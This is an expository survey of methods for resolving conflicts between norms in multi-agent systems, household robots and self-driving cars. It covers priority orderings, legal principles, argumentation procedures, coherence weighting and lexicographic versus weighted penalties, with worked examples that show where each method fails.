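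When the town council of Asnières-sur-Seine debated its fine, the mayor accepted that anybody can be held up now and then, but he complained about a parent who had been seen shopping in a supermarket and then arrived an hour late without apologising. A fine gives that parent a direct reason to come on time, but it can only encourage a parent who was held up to allow more time in future.

Drivers already lose the whole drive when they forget their keys, and they still forget them. An extra fine of 1 would add little to that loss of 5. Where forgetting is the main problem, a reminder will probably help more than a penalty, because it comes just as the person is about to leave.

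Software can also leave out a step without choosing to. If a program has no instruction to check the valve, fining it won't make it do so next time unless the fine leads to a change in the program. Two of the "sanctions" in the yoghurt plant avoid this problem because they deal with a possible cause of the violation. Cleaning a clogged valve, which is more maintenance than punishment, improves the next bottle even if the prospect of being cleaned has no effect on the valve agent's behaviour.

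A support app can't usefully fine the person it is supposed to help, but it can respond differently to different omissions. A designer could write rules in NPL(s) that make the app ignore a forgotten vitamin tablet but call the doctor about forgotten heart medicine. Such rules would only record a ranking that the designer had obtained some other way.

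## Placing norms in an explicit order of priority

A designer can also write the ranking down directly, as a priority ordering. The order may come from a ranking of values, the size of the penalties or an official's decision, and the agent doesn't need to know which. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018) found that most proposals for resolving conflicts rely on such an order. But a long list of norms is tedious to rank by hand, and agents that use the same order in different ways can reach opposite decisions.

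### Authority, specificity and date

Legal systems have far too many rules for anyone to rank individually, so lawyers use three general principles:

- *lex superior*: the norm from the higher authority prevails;
- *lex specialis*: the more specific norm prevails;
- *lex posterior*: the more recent norm prevails.

Software can apply these as default orderings using only each norm's issuer, date and scope, without any information about its purpose. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty: "don't eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers". Nobody knows who issued these rules or when, but the asparagus rule is more specific, so it prevails when asparagus is served.

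The principles can conflict. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2009) describes a team, based on an aircraft carrier, that has to evacuate stranded aid workers. The team must not fly its helicopters in bad weather or share pictures from its drone. When the weather turns bad, its best option is to ask a land-based team for help, but that team needs the pictures. Suppose that headquarters banned the sharing of all drone pictures last year, and that the commander on the carrier now orders the team to share the ones that show the workers. The ban comes from a higher authority, but the commander's order is more specific and more recent.

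The agent therefore also needs an order among the principles. A common choice is authority first, then specificity, then date. Putting authority first stops subordinates from undoing a superior's rule by issuing a narrower one. Here, though, it leaves the workers stranded, which headquarters presumably didn't intend. Putting specificity above date agrees with a legal maxim that a later general law doesn't repeal an earlier special one.

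Santos and colleagues mention other designs that rank the roles an agent plays, always let permissions override prohibitions, or always let prohibitions override permissions. In the BOID architecture, as in N-2APL, the order depends on whether the agent is selfish or social.

### Finding the conflicts

A priority order has no effect until the agent notices a conflict. A direct conflict is visible in the norms themselves, as when one requires an action and another forbids it. An indirect conflict depends on facts about the world. For example, the duty to evacuate the workers conflicts with the ban on pictures only because the weather is bad and the second team can't find the workers without pictures.

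In the full-length version of their survey, Santos and colleagues report that every detection method they cover finds only conflicts between two norms. Suppose an agent has three tasks that take an hour each, all due in two hours. It can complete any two but not all three, so a program that checks the norms in pairs will miss the conflict. The N-2APL scheduler would detect it, because it checks whether a whole set of plans fits in the available time.

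An agent can't violate a permission, so a permission and a prohibition don't strictly conflict. Many methods treat them as conflicting anyway, because the agent has to know whether the permission is an exception to the prohibition.

### Discarding the weaker norm or narrowing it

Once an agent knows which norm is weaker, it can discard that norm or narrow it to the part that doesn't conflict. Discarding is often wasteful. In Joyce's example, an agent should work from nine to five and take a lunch break from twelve to one. If the lunch norm prevails and the agent discards the work norm, it has no work to do all day. Narrowing the work norm leaves it in force from nine to twelve and from one to five. If the work norm prevails, however, narrowing leaves nothing of the lunch norm.

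Vasconcelos and colleagues narrow a norm by adding constraints to it. In their example, an agent must deploy a sensor on a grid, at a position where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 5 and 45. Another norm forbids positions where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. If positions are whole numbers, the obligation covers 1,681 of them and the prohibition 1,456, with an overlap of 1,066. The order determines which norm shrinks:

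- If the prohibition prevails, the obligation keeps the 615 positions where Y is below 15 or above 40.
- If the obligation prevails, the prohibition keeps the 390 positions where X is below 10 or above 50.

Vasconcelos and colleagues count any such overlap as a conflict. But one sensor can't be in 1,681 places at once, so the obligation presumably requires only a single position within its area. The agent can then fulfil both norms by choosing one of the 615 positions that aren't forbidden. Giving the obligation priority would needlessly lift the ban on the other 1,066. An agent should therefore check whether it can satisfy both norms before it consults the order of priority.

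### Three officers and a window

Even a complete order without ties doesn't settle what an agent should do. The standard demonstration is the order puzzle, which Horty and the logician Jörg Hansen have both discussed. Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers, ranked here from weakest to strongest:

1. The Captain: in winter, turn on the heating.
2. The Major: in winter, keep the window shut.
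3. The Colonel: if the heating is on, open the window.

It is winter. In *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) compare three procedures for deciding what O'Reilly should do.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the strongest norm whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict anything already established. At first only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, because nothing has yet required heating. The Major outranks the Captain, so the window stays shut. Greedy then applies the Captain's order, and the heating goes on. This meets the condition of the Colonel's order, but Greedy can't apply it because it contradicts the earlier conclusion about the window.

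*Reduction* starts with a guess at the answer. It finds all the norms that would apply if the guess were right, removes their conditions and runs Greedy on them. The guess is accepted only if Greedy returns it. Suppose the guess is that the heating is on and the window open. All three orders then apply, and Greedy takes the Colonel's first, skips the Major's and adds the Captain's, which gives heating on and window open, as guessed. No other guess works, because any guess that includes heating leads to this same result, and any guess without heating leads to a result that includes it.

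*Optimization* first builds a set of norms that O'Reilly can obey together, adding them from strongest to weakest. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by keeping the window shut and the heating off. He could not also obey the Captain, so Optimization leaves the Captain's order out. It then runs Greedy on the other two orders. Only the Major's applies, so the only resulting obligation is to shut the window.

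| Procedure | Heating | Window | Officer disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | shut | Colonel |
| Reduction | on | open | Major |
| Optimization | not required, so off | shut | Captain |

These results match those of Liao and colleagues, but a program that implemented their formal definition of Greedy as printed would give a different result. The definition excludes a norm only if both the norm's conclusion and its opposite are already in force, so the program would include the Colonel's order, and O'Reilly would have to both open the window and keep it shut. Their worked example uses the sensible test, which excludes a norm if the opposite of its conclusion is in force.

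The procedures can give different results only when obeying one norm brings another into force. If the heating is already on for some other reason, then under all three, O'Reilly must open the window. A designer whose norms depend only on outside facts, such as the weather, can use Greedy, the simplest of the three.

When norms do trigger each other, Optimization is the natural choice if rank represents the loss from a violation, because it drops the weakest order. However, its result doesn't include the requirement that the heating stay off. If O'Reilly turns it on, he will have to disobey the Major or the Colonel. Liao and colleagues deliberately exclude inferences of this kind, so the designer would have to add them.

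Reduction can fail to produce any answer. Suppose the weakest order is to turn on the heating in winter, the middle one is to open the window if the heating is on, and the strongest is to turn off the heating if the window is open. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open, Greedy returns heating off and window open. If that result becomes the guess, Greedy returns only heating off. Greedy doesn't return any other guess unchanged either.

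Liao and colleagues also translate the procedures into arguments. O'Reilly's argument for opening the window runs from winter to heating and from heating to the window, while the argument for keeping it shut is shorter. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest norm, the argument for opening the window has strength 1 and loses to the other, which has strength 2 from the Major's norm. If an argument is as strong as its last norm, the one for opening the window has strength 3 and wins. They prove that, when no two norms are tied in priority, the weakest-norm rule always gives the same result as Greedy, and the last-norm rule always gives the same result as Reduction. To reproduce Optimization, they add a rule that rejects any argument containing a norm outside the set that O'Reilly can obey together.

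### Colouring a graph of conflicts

Joyce's dissertation, which appeared online in 2025, handles many conflicts at once. It represents each norm as a point and draws a line between any two norms that conflict. An algorithm then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Norms that share a colour are compatible, so the agent can keep one colour and discard the rest. To choose which colour to keep, the method counts how many conflicts each colour's norms would win under the priority ordering and, in the version Joyce tested, subtracts the number they would lose.

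Choosing norms by this score can discard the most important one. Suppose a reception robot has five norms. The strongest is to leave the building when the fire alarm sounds, and the next is to stay at the desk all day. The other three are to fetch the post, water the plants and empty the bins, all of which require leaving the desk. Staying at the desk conflicts with all the others, so it gets its own colour. It outranks three of them and is outranked by one, for a score of 2. The other four norms share a colour with a score of −2. The robot therefore stays at its desk during a fire, although dropping that norm would have let it follow the other four.

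A simpler method avoids the problem. The robot can go through its norms from strongest to weakest and keep each one that doesn't conflict with a norm it has already kept. It would keep the fire norm, drop the desk norm and keep all three errands.

Joyce tested the method on random conflicts among 16 norms, with ten trials for each number of conflicts from 1 to 240, and counted the norms it kept. The method kept more norms than a procedure that dropped conflicting norms at random. An improved version, which adds any leftover norm that conflicts with nothing in the chosen colour, kept about as many as the published results for the largest conflict-free set. Joyce also reports that both versions kept fewer than an earlier method based on "preferred extensions", which are conflict-free sets that can defend themselves against every objection. This comparison is suspect because a preferred extension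 cannot be larger than the largest conflict-free set, so the published curves probably measure different things.

In another test, Joyce scored the results by the priority of the norms kept instead of their number. The improved version kept more norms than the basic one but scored no higher. The most advanced versions keep every norm and narrow the weaker ones, but Joyce didn't test these. The formula for *lex posterior* favors the earlier norm instead of the later one, so anyone who reuses it would need to reverse it.

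### People who change their minds

People who issue norms often keep adding to them. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, model what a listener should conclude from a series of instructions. An obligation to perform a specific action implies an obligation to perform the more general one, so anyone who must help cook must also cook. Prohibitions work in the opposite direction, so "don't cook" also rules out helping to cook. Each conclusion holds by default until a later instruction contradicts it.

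Suppose someone forbids the listener to cook vegetables on Monday, and later insists that the listener help cook them in the morning. The listener should then help on Monday morning, but the ban still covers other ways of cooking vegetables. If the instructions come in the opposite order, the ban cancels the duty to help on Monday morning. A later general norm then defeats an earlier specific one, contrary to the legal maxim.

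Olson and colleagues call *lex specialis* a "red herring" and argue that many of its apparent successes involve no conflict. For example, someone who must cook on Monday but may not cook vegetables in the morning can obey both instructions by making an omelette. Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about the calculus but report no experiments.

The argument is convincing for a person giving instructions, but less so for a rulebook. Suppose a book of manners lists the asparagus rule on page 3 and the general rule against eating with fingers on page 9. If the software treats page order as time order, the general rule cancels the exception, and the guests have to use forks. When the order of norms carries no information, it is still better to let the more specific norm prevail. The calculus also covers only one person's norms, so it can't resolve a disagreement between headquarters and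 a commander.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) build a related method into SocialBot, a program that answers questions about what people like. Before it shares somebody's preferences, it checks whether that person would permit this. If the person has said nothing on the matter, the answer is no. For a less sensitive activity, a designer can choose the opposite default. Under the cautious default, SocialBot resolves conflicts as follows:

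- A later prohibition cancels a permission if it covers everything the permission covers.
- A later permission makes an exception to a prohibition that covers at least as much.
- If a prohibition is narrower than a permission, or the two only partly overlap, the prohibition prevails wherever both apply, whichever came first.

In one test dialogue, a user called Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. The prohibition covers all drinks but only one listener, while the permission covers one drink and every listener. Neither rule falls entirely within the other, so when Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot refuses to say.

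SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 dialogues of a synthetic test set. The dialogues cover the possible types of conflict, but each contains only two norms, and the researchers themselves decided which answers were correct. The result therefore shows that the program follows its rules, but not that users would agree with them. For example, Plato may well have meant his remark about juice as an exception for everyone, including Socrates.

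SocialBot also treats obligations as permissions. If a patient says that it must share her health conditions with her children, it may do so when they ask, but it will never contact them on its own. This is safe for a program that protects private information, but it would make a reminder program useless. If a driver told such a program that finding the car keys was obligatory, it would not remind the driver to find them before leaving.

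### Ties, gaps and cycles

Liao and colleagues define their procedures only for rankings in which no two norms are tied. If one major orders the window opened and another of equal rank orders it shut, Greedy would add both commands in the same step and produce a contradiction. Joyce's algorithms break ties arbitrarily, which avoids the contradiction but makes the agent hard to predict. SocialBot's preference for prohibitions is predictable, but it favours doing nothing, which could be the wrong choice for a robot that delivers medicine.

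A more careful agent can try every way of breaking the tie and act on whatever the results have in common. In the example of the two majors and the Captain, both results include turning on the heating, so the agent would do that and ask somebody about the window. This works for a few ties, but ten norms of equal rank can be put in more than 3.6 million orders.

The order has a gap where nobody has compared two norms. This differs from a tie, in which two norms are ranked as equally strong. A gap matters only when the two norms conflict. When a person then decides which norm prevails, the agent can add that ranking to the order and reuse it in later conflicts.

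Cycles are harder to spot, and sensible principles can produce them. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot applies specificity first and then date. The same manager gives it three instructions:

- Monday: take refrigerated medicine to the pharmacy.
- Tuesday: take urgent parcels to the front desk.
- Wednesday: take medicine to the storeroom.

On Thursday an urgent parcel of refrigerated medicine arrives. The pharmacy takes priority over the storeroom because Monday's instruction is more specific than Wednesday's. The storeroom takes priority over the front desk because Wednesday's instruction is later than Tuesday's and neither is more specific than the other. The front desk takes priority over the pharmacy for the same reason, since Tuesday is later than Monday, so each destination ranks below another.

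The cycle arises because specificity leaves some pairs unranked, and date then ranks those pairs in an order that conflicts with the specificity ranking. Using only authority and date would prevent cycles, provided every norm has its own date, but would lose the exceptions that specificity protects. Giving each norm a number also prevents cycles, though someone has to choose the numbers. If neither method is used, the software should check for cycles whenever someone adds a norm and prompt a person to decide which instruction should be overridden.

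### Keeping a long list in order

A list of 100 norms contains 4,950 pairs, which is too many to compare one by one, so a designer might sort the norms into a few ranked groups and compare individual norms only within a group. Ranked groups can also limit mistakes when someone adds a norm, because a minor norm placed in a low group can't accidentally outrank a fire safety norm in a higher one.

The list also changes while the agents are working. *Managing conflict resolution in norm-regulated environments* (Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2008) points out that agents' own actions can fulfil obligations, lift prohibitions and revoke permissions. *Strategies for Resolving Normative Conflict That Depends on Execution Order* (Belchior, dos Santos and da Silva, 2018) addresses conflicts that depend on the order in which things happen. A designer can't catch every conflict by checking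 the list before the system starts, so the agent has to keep checking.

Narrowing makes these changes harder to manage. Suppose an office abolishes its lunch break. If the agent has overwritten the work norm with its narrowed version, it will still have no obligation to work between twelve and one. With many norms, a single removal may require the agent to undo a long chain of earlier edits. Olson and colleagues avoid this by leaving the original instructions unchanged and working out the exceptions whenever the agent needs them. This takes more computation at each decision, but the delay would hardly matter for a household list.

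### Choosing norms that fit together

Natalia Criado, Elizabeth Black and Michael Luck doubt that anyone can write a fixed order that works in every situation. They propose that an agent work out which set of norms best fits its current beliefs and goals. Santos and colleagues describe a similar, earlier design by Criado and others, in which the agent chooses the most coherent subset of its norms for the context.

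Theories of coherence usually represent beliefs, goals and norms as points connected by weighted links. A positive link is satisfied if the agent accepts both of the points it connects or rejects both, and a negative link is satisfied if the agent accepts exactly one. The agent chooses which points to accept so that the total weight of the satisfied links is as high as possible.

Here is a simplified version of the rescue. The duty to evacuate has a positive link of 0.9 to the goal of saving the workers. The ban on sharing pictures has a positive link of 0.4 to the goal of keeping the drone's abilities secret. In bad weather a negative link of 0.8 joins the two norms. The agent accepts both goals, which leaves four choices:

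| Norms accepted | Workers in danger | Workers safe until morning |
|---|---|---|
| evacuate only | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| ban only | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| both | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

While the workers are in danger, the agent should evacuate them and share the pictures. If it learns that they have found shelter, evacuating them tonight does little to save them, so the link falls to 0.1 and the ban prevails. A fixed order would need an extra norm for this case, written in advance by someone who had foreseen it. The method also compares whole sets of norms, so it can handle conflicts among more than two norms.

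This flexibility has drawbacks. Somebody has to supply the weights, and the number of combinations doubles with each added norm, so 20 norms give more than a million. Other agents will find it harder to predict which norms the agent will obey, because they can't see its beliefs and goals. The agent's goals can also be bad. If it mainly wants to save fuel, it might find that the most coherent plan is to leave the workers where they are.

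## Choosing between a strict order and numerical weights

A designer has to decide whether many small norm violations can together outweigh one large one, just as several weak links can outweigh a strong one when an agent adds up weighted links. Numerical weights allow this because the agent adds up the weights of all the violations in each plan and picks the plan with the lowest total, while a strict order rules it out however many small violations there are. N-2APL had to use a strict order because its ranking of sanctions contains no amounts to add.

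Both a strict order and numerical weights can produce absurd behaviour. A household robot that strictly ranks avoiding damage above not interrupting people would interrupt every phone call for years to avoid one scratch. A robot that adds up weights might let somebody get hurt if preventing the injury meant leaving a very large number of floors dirty.

### A cleaning robot that can suspend its norms

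Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, chose weights. They simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot in a home with two rooms and a person who wanders between them making messes. The robot has up to four norms, written in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" (G) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. Slightly simplified, the norms are:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
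|---|---|---|
| keep all rooms clean | G *roomsClean* | 1 |
| don't talk to people who are speaking | G (¬*talk* U ¬*talking*) | 5 |
| don't get damaged | G ¬*robotDamaged* | 200 |
| don't injure people or let them be injured | G ¬*injured* | 40,000 |

If the robot can't obey all its norms, every plan has zero chance of obeying them all, so a planner that only maximised this chance couldn't rank the plans. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state keeps track of the norm. At each time step the robot can suspend any norm, in which case that norm's automaton skips the step and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A penalty *t* steps in the future is multiplied by 0.99^*t*, and the robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected total.

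In the first of four scenarios, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't obey this norm all the time, because the person keeps making messes and the battery keeps running down. It suspends the norm while it recharges, since a dead battery would leave the rooms dirty forever.

In the second, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and vacuuming up the puddle carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if it is messy.

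The third scenario has broken glass, which damages the robot if it vacuums and injures the person if they walk in. The person changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 per step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming is only 200, so the robot vacuums despite the damage.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, after which there is a 0.8 chance that the call is still going on. The robot can warn them and then leave the glass where it is, at a cost of

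5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

Under that plan, the robot would have no reason to clean up anything else once it has given up on the glass. The cleaning norm covers all the rooms together, so the penalty stays the same however dirty the rest of the home gets. The problem doesn't appear in this scenario because the person makes no new messes. A separate norm for each room would fix it, but would also change the ranking. If each room's norm had a weight of 1, the penalty for leaving three rooms dirty forever would be 300, which is more than the penalty for one step of damage.

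### What the weights add up to

The second term in that sum, 1 / (1 − 0.99), is the cost of suspending the cleaning norm forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, suspending any norm forever costs 100 times its weight:

| Norm | One step | Forever |
|---|---|---|
| clean rooms | 1 | 100 |
| no interrupting | 5 | 500 |
| no damage | 200 | 20,000 |
| no injury | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

Even endless dirt therefore doesn't outweigh a single step of damage, just as under a strict order, but 51 consecutive steps of interruption do. Injury is in effect strictly above everything else, at least if it is certain and immediate, because suspending the other three norms forever adds up to only 20,600.

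These relations depend on the discount factor as much as on the weights. If a programmer changed it from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps to make the robot plan further ahead, the total penalty for endless dirt would rise to 1,000. In the last scenario, the robot would then vacuum up the glass despite the damage, because the ranking of the norms would have changed even though the weights had not.

Discounting also makes a later injury count for less. An injury 528 time steps away counts as 40,000 × 0.99^528, or about 198, which is less than one time step of damage now. Suppose the robot is about to be locked out of a room with broken glass on the floor, and a child will certainly be hurt by the glass 528 time steps later, which is less than nine hours if each lasts a minute. The robot will leave the glass there to avoid one time step of damage to itself.

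Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future violations "debatable", but the alternatives they mention have problems too. A planner with a fixed horizon ignores everything beyond it. A planner that minimises the average cost per step over an infinite future ignores anything temporary, because the cost of one injury averaged over infinitely many steps is zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave strict orders to future work.

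### Weights that reproduce a strict order

A designer who wants a strict order but has software that minimises a single number can use weights that are far enough apart. If the agent can violate each norm at most *k* times, the weights can be powers of *k* + 1, starting with 1 for the lowest norm. For three norms and *k* = 9, they are 1, 10 and 100. Nine violations of each of the two lower norms add up to 9 + 90 = 99, which is less than the 100 for one violation of the top norm. Each digit of the total is the number of violations of one norm, so 307 means three violations of the top norm, none of the middle one and seven of the lowest.

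In general, the norms below the one with weight (*k* + 1)^*i* can cost at most

*k* × (1 + (*k* + 1) + … + (*k* + 1)^(*i* − 1)) = (*k* + 1)^*i* − 1

which is always 1 too little to outweigh it. The doubling utilities of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues are the case *k* = 1, and they failed when several norms supported the same value because this broke the limit of one. For the cleaning robot, discounting caps the cost of any norm at 100 times its weight, so *k* is 100 and the weights for a fully strict order would be 1, 101, 10,201 and 1,030,301.

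*Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) uses the same method in reverse. It divides the less important of two objectives by one more than the highest value that objective can reach. The less important objective then always contributes less than 1, so it can only break ties.

The rule needs a reliable limit on the number of violations, which must also come in whole units. Suppose the top norm penalizes speeding with a weight of 100 per second. Speeding for a thousandth of a second adds a penalty of only 0.1, so the agent will do it to avoid one violation of the lowest norm. Larger weights shorten the speeding that the agent will accept but can't eliminate it. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) points out that no function that assigns a single number to each outcome can represent a strict order over two continuous quantities.

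However, an agent only has to find the best plan, which can be easier than representing the whole order. In a linear program, where all costs and limits are straight-line functions, a large enough base always gives the same best solutions as the strict order. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) uses this well-known result in a proof. The base can sometimes be small. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) used powers of 2, which were enough in every test problem that the solver finished in time.

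Software that can compare lists can apply a strict order without weights. It counts the violations of each norm, lists the counts from highest priority to lowest, and compares two plans by the first count that differs. A plan with counts (0, 9, 9) therefore beats one with (1, 0, 0). This works equally well with a thousand violations or a fraction of one. Weights are useful mainly because many fast optimisers accept only a single number.

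### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Most practical experience with strict orders comes from self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that the company nuTonomy used on its cars. A rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the function could return 1 whenever the car goes over the limit, but if a car had to break the limit, slowing down again would not reduce the measured violation. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car speeds, or to multiply that time by how far it exceeds the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash will still brake.

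A rulebook can rank one rule above another, tie them, or leave them unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the rulebook ranks every pair of rules without ties, the ranking is a strict order.

One of their tests shows how much a strict order can sacrifice to satisfy its top rules. The planner receives input indicating that two vehicles have appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, and that the car can't stop in time. The vehicle in the car's own lane is driving against the traffic. If one rule covers all collisions, the car swerves into the other lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank above collisions that are somebody else's, it stays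 in its lane and crashes at a higher speed. The order ignores the size of the difference in speed, so in principle the planner would choose a fatal crash that was somebody else's fault over a minor one that was the car's own.

A designer who thinks that fault should matter without always being decisive can give the two collision rules the same rank and merge them into a weighted sum. Rulebooks allow this for any tied rules, so a designer can combine a strict order between ranks with weights inside each rank. Designers can also add a priority between two unranked rules, or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference that the rulebook already implied.

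Their production system had about 15 rules. They estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. With that many rules, weights that are powers of *k* + 1 become unwieldy. If the car could violate each of 200 separately ranked rules up to nine times, the top weight would be 10^199. Twelve groups of about 17 rules, with up to 153 violations per group, bring this down to roughly 10^24. That is still too much for the standard number format, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Adding 1 to 10^16 in this format gives 10^16, so the computer would lose the least important violations.

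Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't choose the most important priorities, and that regulators should set those for safety and liability after a public debate. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other groups as open. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars that builds on rulebooks, notes that priorities may also need to vary between driving scenarios, and that redefining them pair by pair is very inefficient.

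### Turning a hierarchy into a reward

The number of possible combinations of satisfied and violated rules doubles with each rule, so a planner that had to consider them all would be slow. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this by converting the strict order into a reward that a standard optimiser can maximise. For *N* rules, the reward of a plan is

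*R* = Σ (*a*^(*N* − *i* + 1) × step(*ρ*ᵢ) + *ρ*ᵢ / *N*)

Here *ρ*ᵢ measures how comfortably the plan satisfies rule *i*, and is negative if the plan violates it. The step function is 1 if the plan satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and *a* is any number above 2. For three rules and their choice of *a* = 2.01, the first part of the reward is:

| Rank | Satisfied rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 14.17 |
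| 2 | 1, 2 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

This is the *k* = 1 rule with slightly larger gaps between the ranks. The second part of the reward, the average of the *ρ*ᵢ, separates plans of the same rank. Veer and colleagues limit the size of each *ρ*ᵢ so that this average can never reverse the order of two ranks.

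The tie-breaker works badly when a crash is unavoidable. Every remaining plan then violates the top rule, and the average gives the severity of that violation no more weight than how far the car stays under the speed limit. A rulebook that measured the crash's kinetic energy would minimise that energy before applying the lower-ranked rules.

A step function also has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so Veer and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve, and their proof no longer applies. Take two rules, "no collision" and "keep off the shoulder", with *a* = 2.01 and the curve from one of their illustrations. A plan that only just satisfies the first rule (*ρ* = 0.01) and clearly violates the second (*ρ* = −1) scores 1.83. A plan that only just violates the first (*ρ* = −0.01) and clearly satisfies the second (*ρ* = 1) scores 4.22. The optimiser would select the second plan, although it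 breaks the more important rule. A designer can catch such errors by comparing the final candidates using the original step function.

In simulation, the planner handled four road scenarios and two intersections without any change to its settings, apart from an added rule for stop signs. It needed at most 0.133 seconds per plan. The road hierarchy was, from most to least important:

1. Don't collide.
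2. Don't cross a solid lane line.
3. Don't cross a dashed lane line.
4. Be aligned with the lane by the end of the plan.
5. Drive at 2 m/s or more.
6. Drive at 15 m/s or less.

In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the car is slow enough to stop behind it. The car stops because crossing a line ranks as worse than driving too slowly. If the vehicle ahead has broken down, the car will stay there until somebody tows it away, even if the next lane is empty, because no amount of waiting outweighs crossing even a dashed line. Censi and colleagues avoid this in one of their examples by ranking a rule against getting blocked above lane keeping. With a strict order, the designer has to foresee such cases and write rules for them, whereas with weights the penalty for waiting would eventually exceed the penalty for crossing the line.

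### How large the weights have to be

Engineers often separate ranks by a factor of ten and hope that this is enough. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) checked this practice at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*. In their simulated vehicle, safety ranks above the law, the law above comfort, and comfort above performance, such as keeping to the desired speed.

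The gaps between weights can be irrelevant. For example, a delivery van may have a top norm that allows at most eight parcels and a lesser norm that allows at most three fragile ones. Fragile parcels earn 2 and ordinary ones earn 1. Under a strict order, the van loads three fragile parcels and five ordinary ones. Adding a ninth, ordinary parcel would earn 1 more, as would swapping an ordinary parcel for a fourth fragile one. Any weights above 1 therefore prevent both violations, so equal weights work as well as 100 and 10. The van can obey both norms at once, so the weights only have to exceed what it could earn by breaking them. Large gaps matter when the norms conflict.

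Hajieghrary and colleagues then calculated, for recorded driving situations, which weights would produce the same plan as a strict order. They found usable weights for 11 of 14 kinds of situation. In nine of the 11, the weights they selected for the three ranks were equal or had a ratio of about 2:1:1, whereas the standard ratio is 100:10:1. In three of the nine, the selected weights are the midpoint of the range they allowed, which suggests that almost any sufficiently large weights would have worked and weakens the evidence for equal weights. In a separate check of two kinds of situation, comfort needed a weight of at least about 89, but the standard weights gave it 10.

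No single set of weights reproduced the strict order at every sampled moment of any episode. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, weights that worked at one moment still worked at the next in only 9 of 82 cases. In closed-loop simulation, the calibrated weights did better than the standard ones in five kinds of scenario and worse in four, with two ties, so there is no good evidence yet that calibration improves the driving.

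They also prove that squared penalties can't enforce a norm exactly if breaking it brings any gain. Suppose an agent gains 1 for each unit by which it exceeds a limit, and incurs a penalty of 100 times the square of the excess. It does best by exceeding the limit by 0.005. Doubling the weight halves the excess but never removes it, because the penalty for a small enough excess is always less than the gain. A penalty proportional to the violation doesn't have this flaw.

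The exact alternative is to optimise one rank at a time. The planner first minimises violations of the top rank, then minimises those of the second rank without making the first any worse, and so on. With three ranks and a performance goal, this takes four optimisations per plan instead of one. Penlington and colleagues point out that an optimiser that considers only the top rule can also get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better and the lower rules might have guided it there. Their method starts with all the rules in one sum and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower ones. It did better than the rank-by-rank method in a driving case study, but they guarantee only that it ends at a plan where no small change improves the top rule, which is no stronger than the guarantee for the rank-by-rank method.

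### Tiny risks and strict orders

The strict orders discussed so far compare outcomes that the agent can predict. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows where the other vehicles will go, and leave uncertainty to future work. In a real home or on a real road, almost every action has some chance of violating the top norm, so a strict order would choose the action with the lowest chance, however small the difference and regardless of the lower norms.

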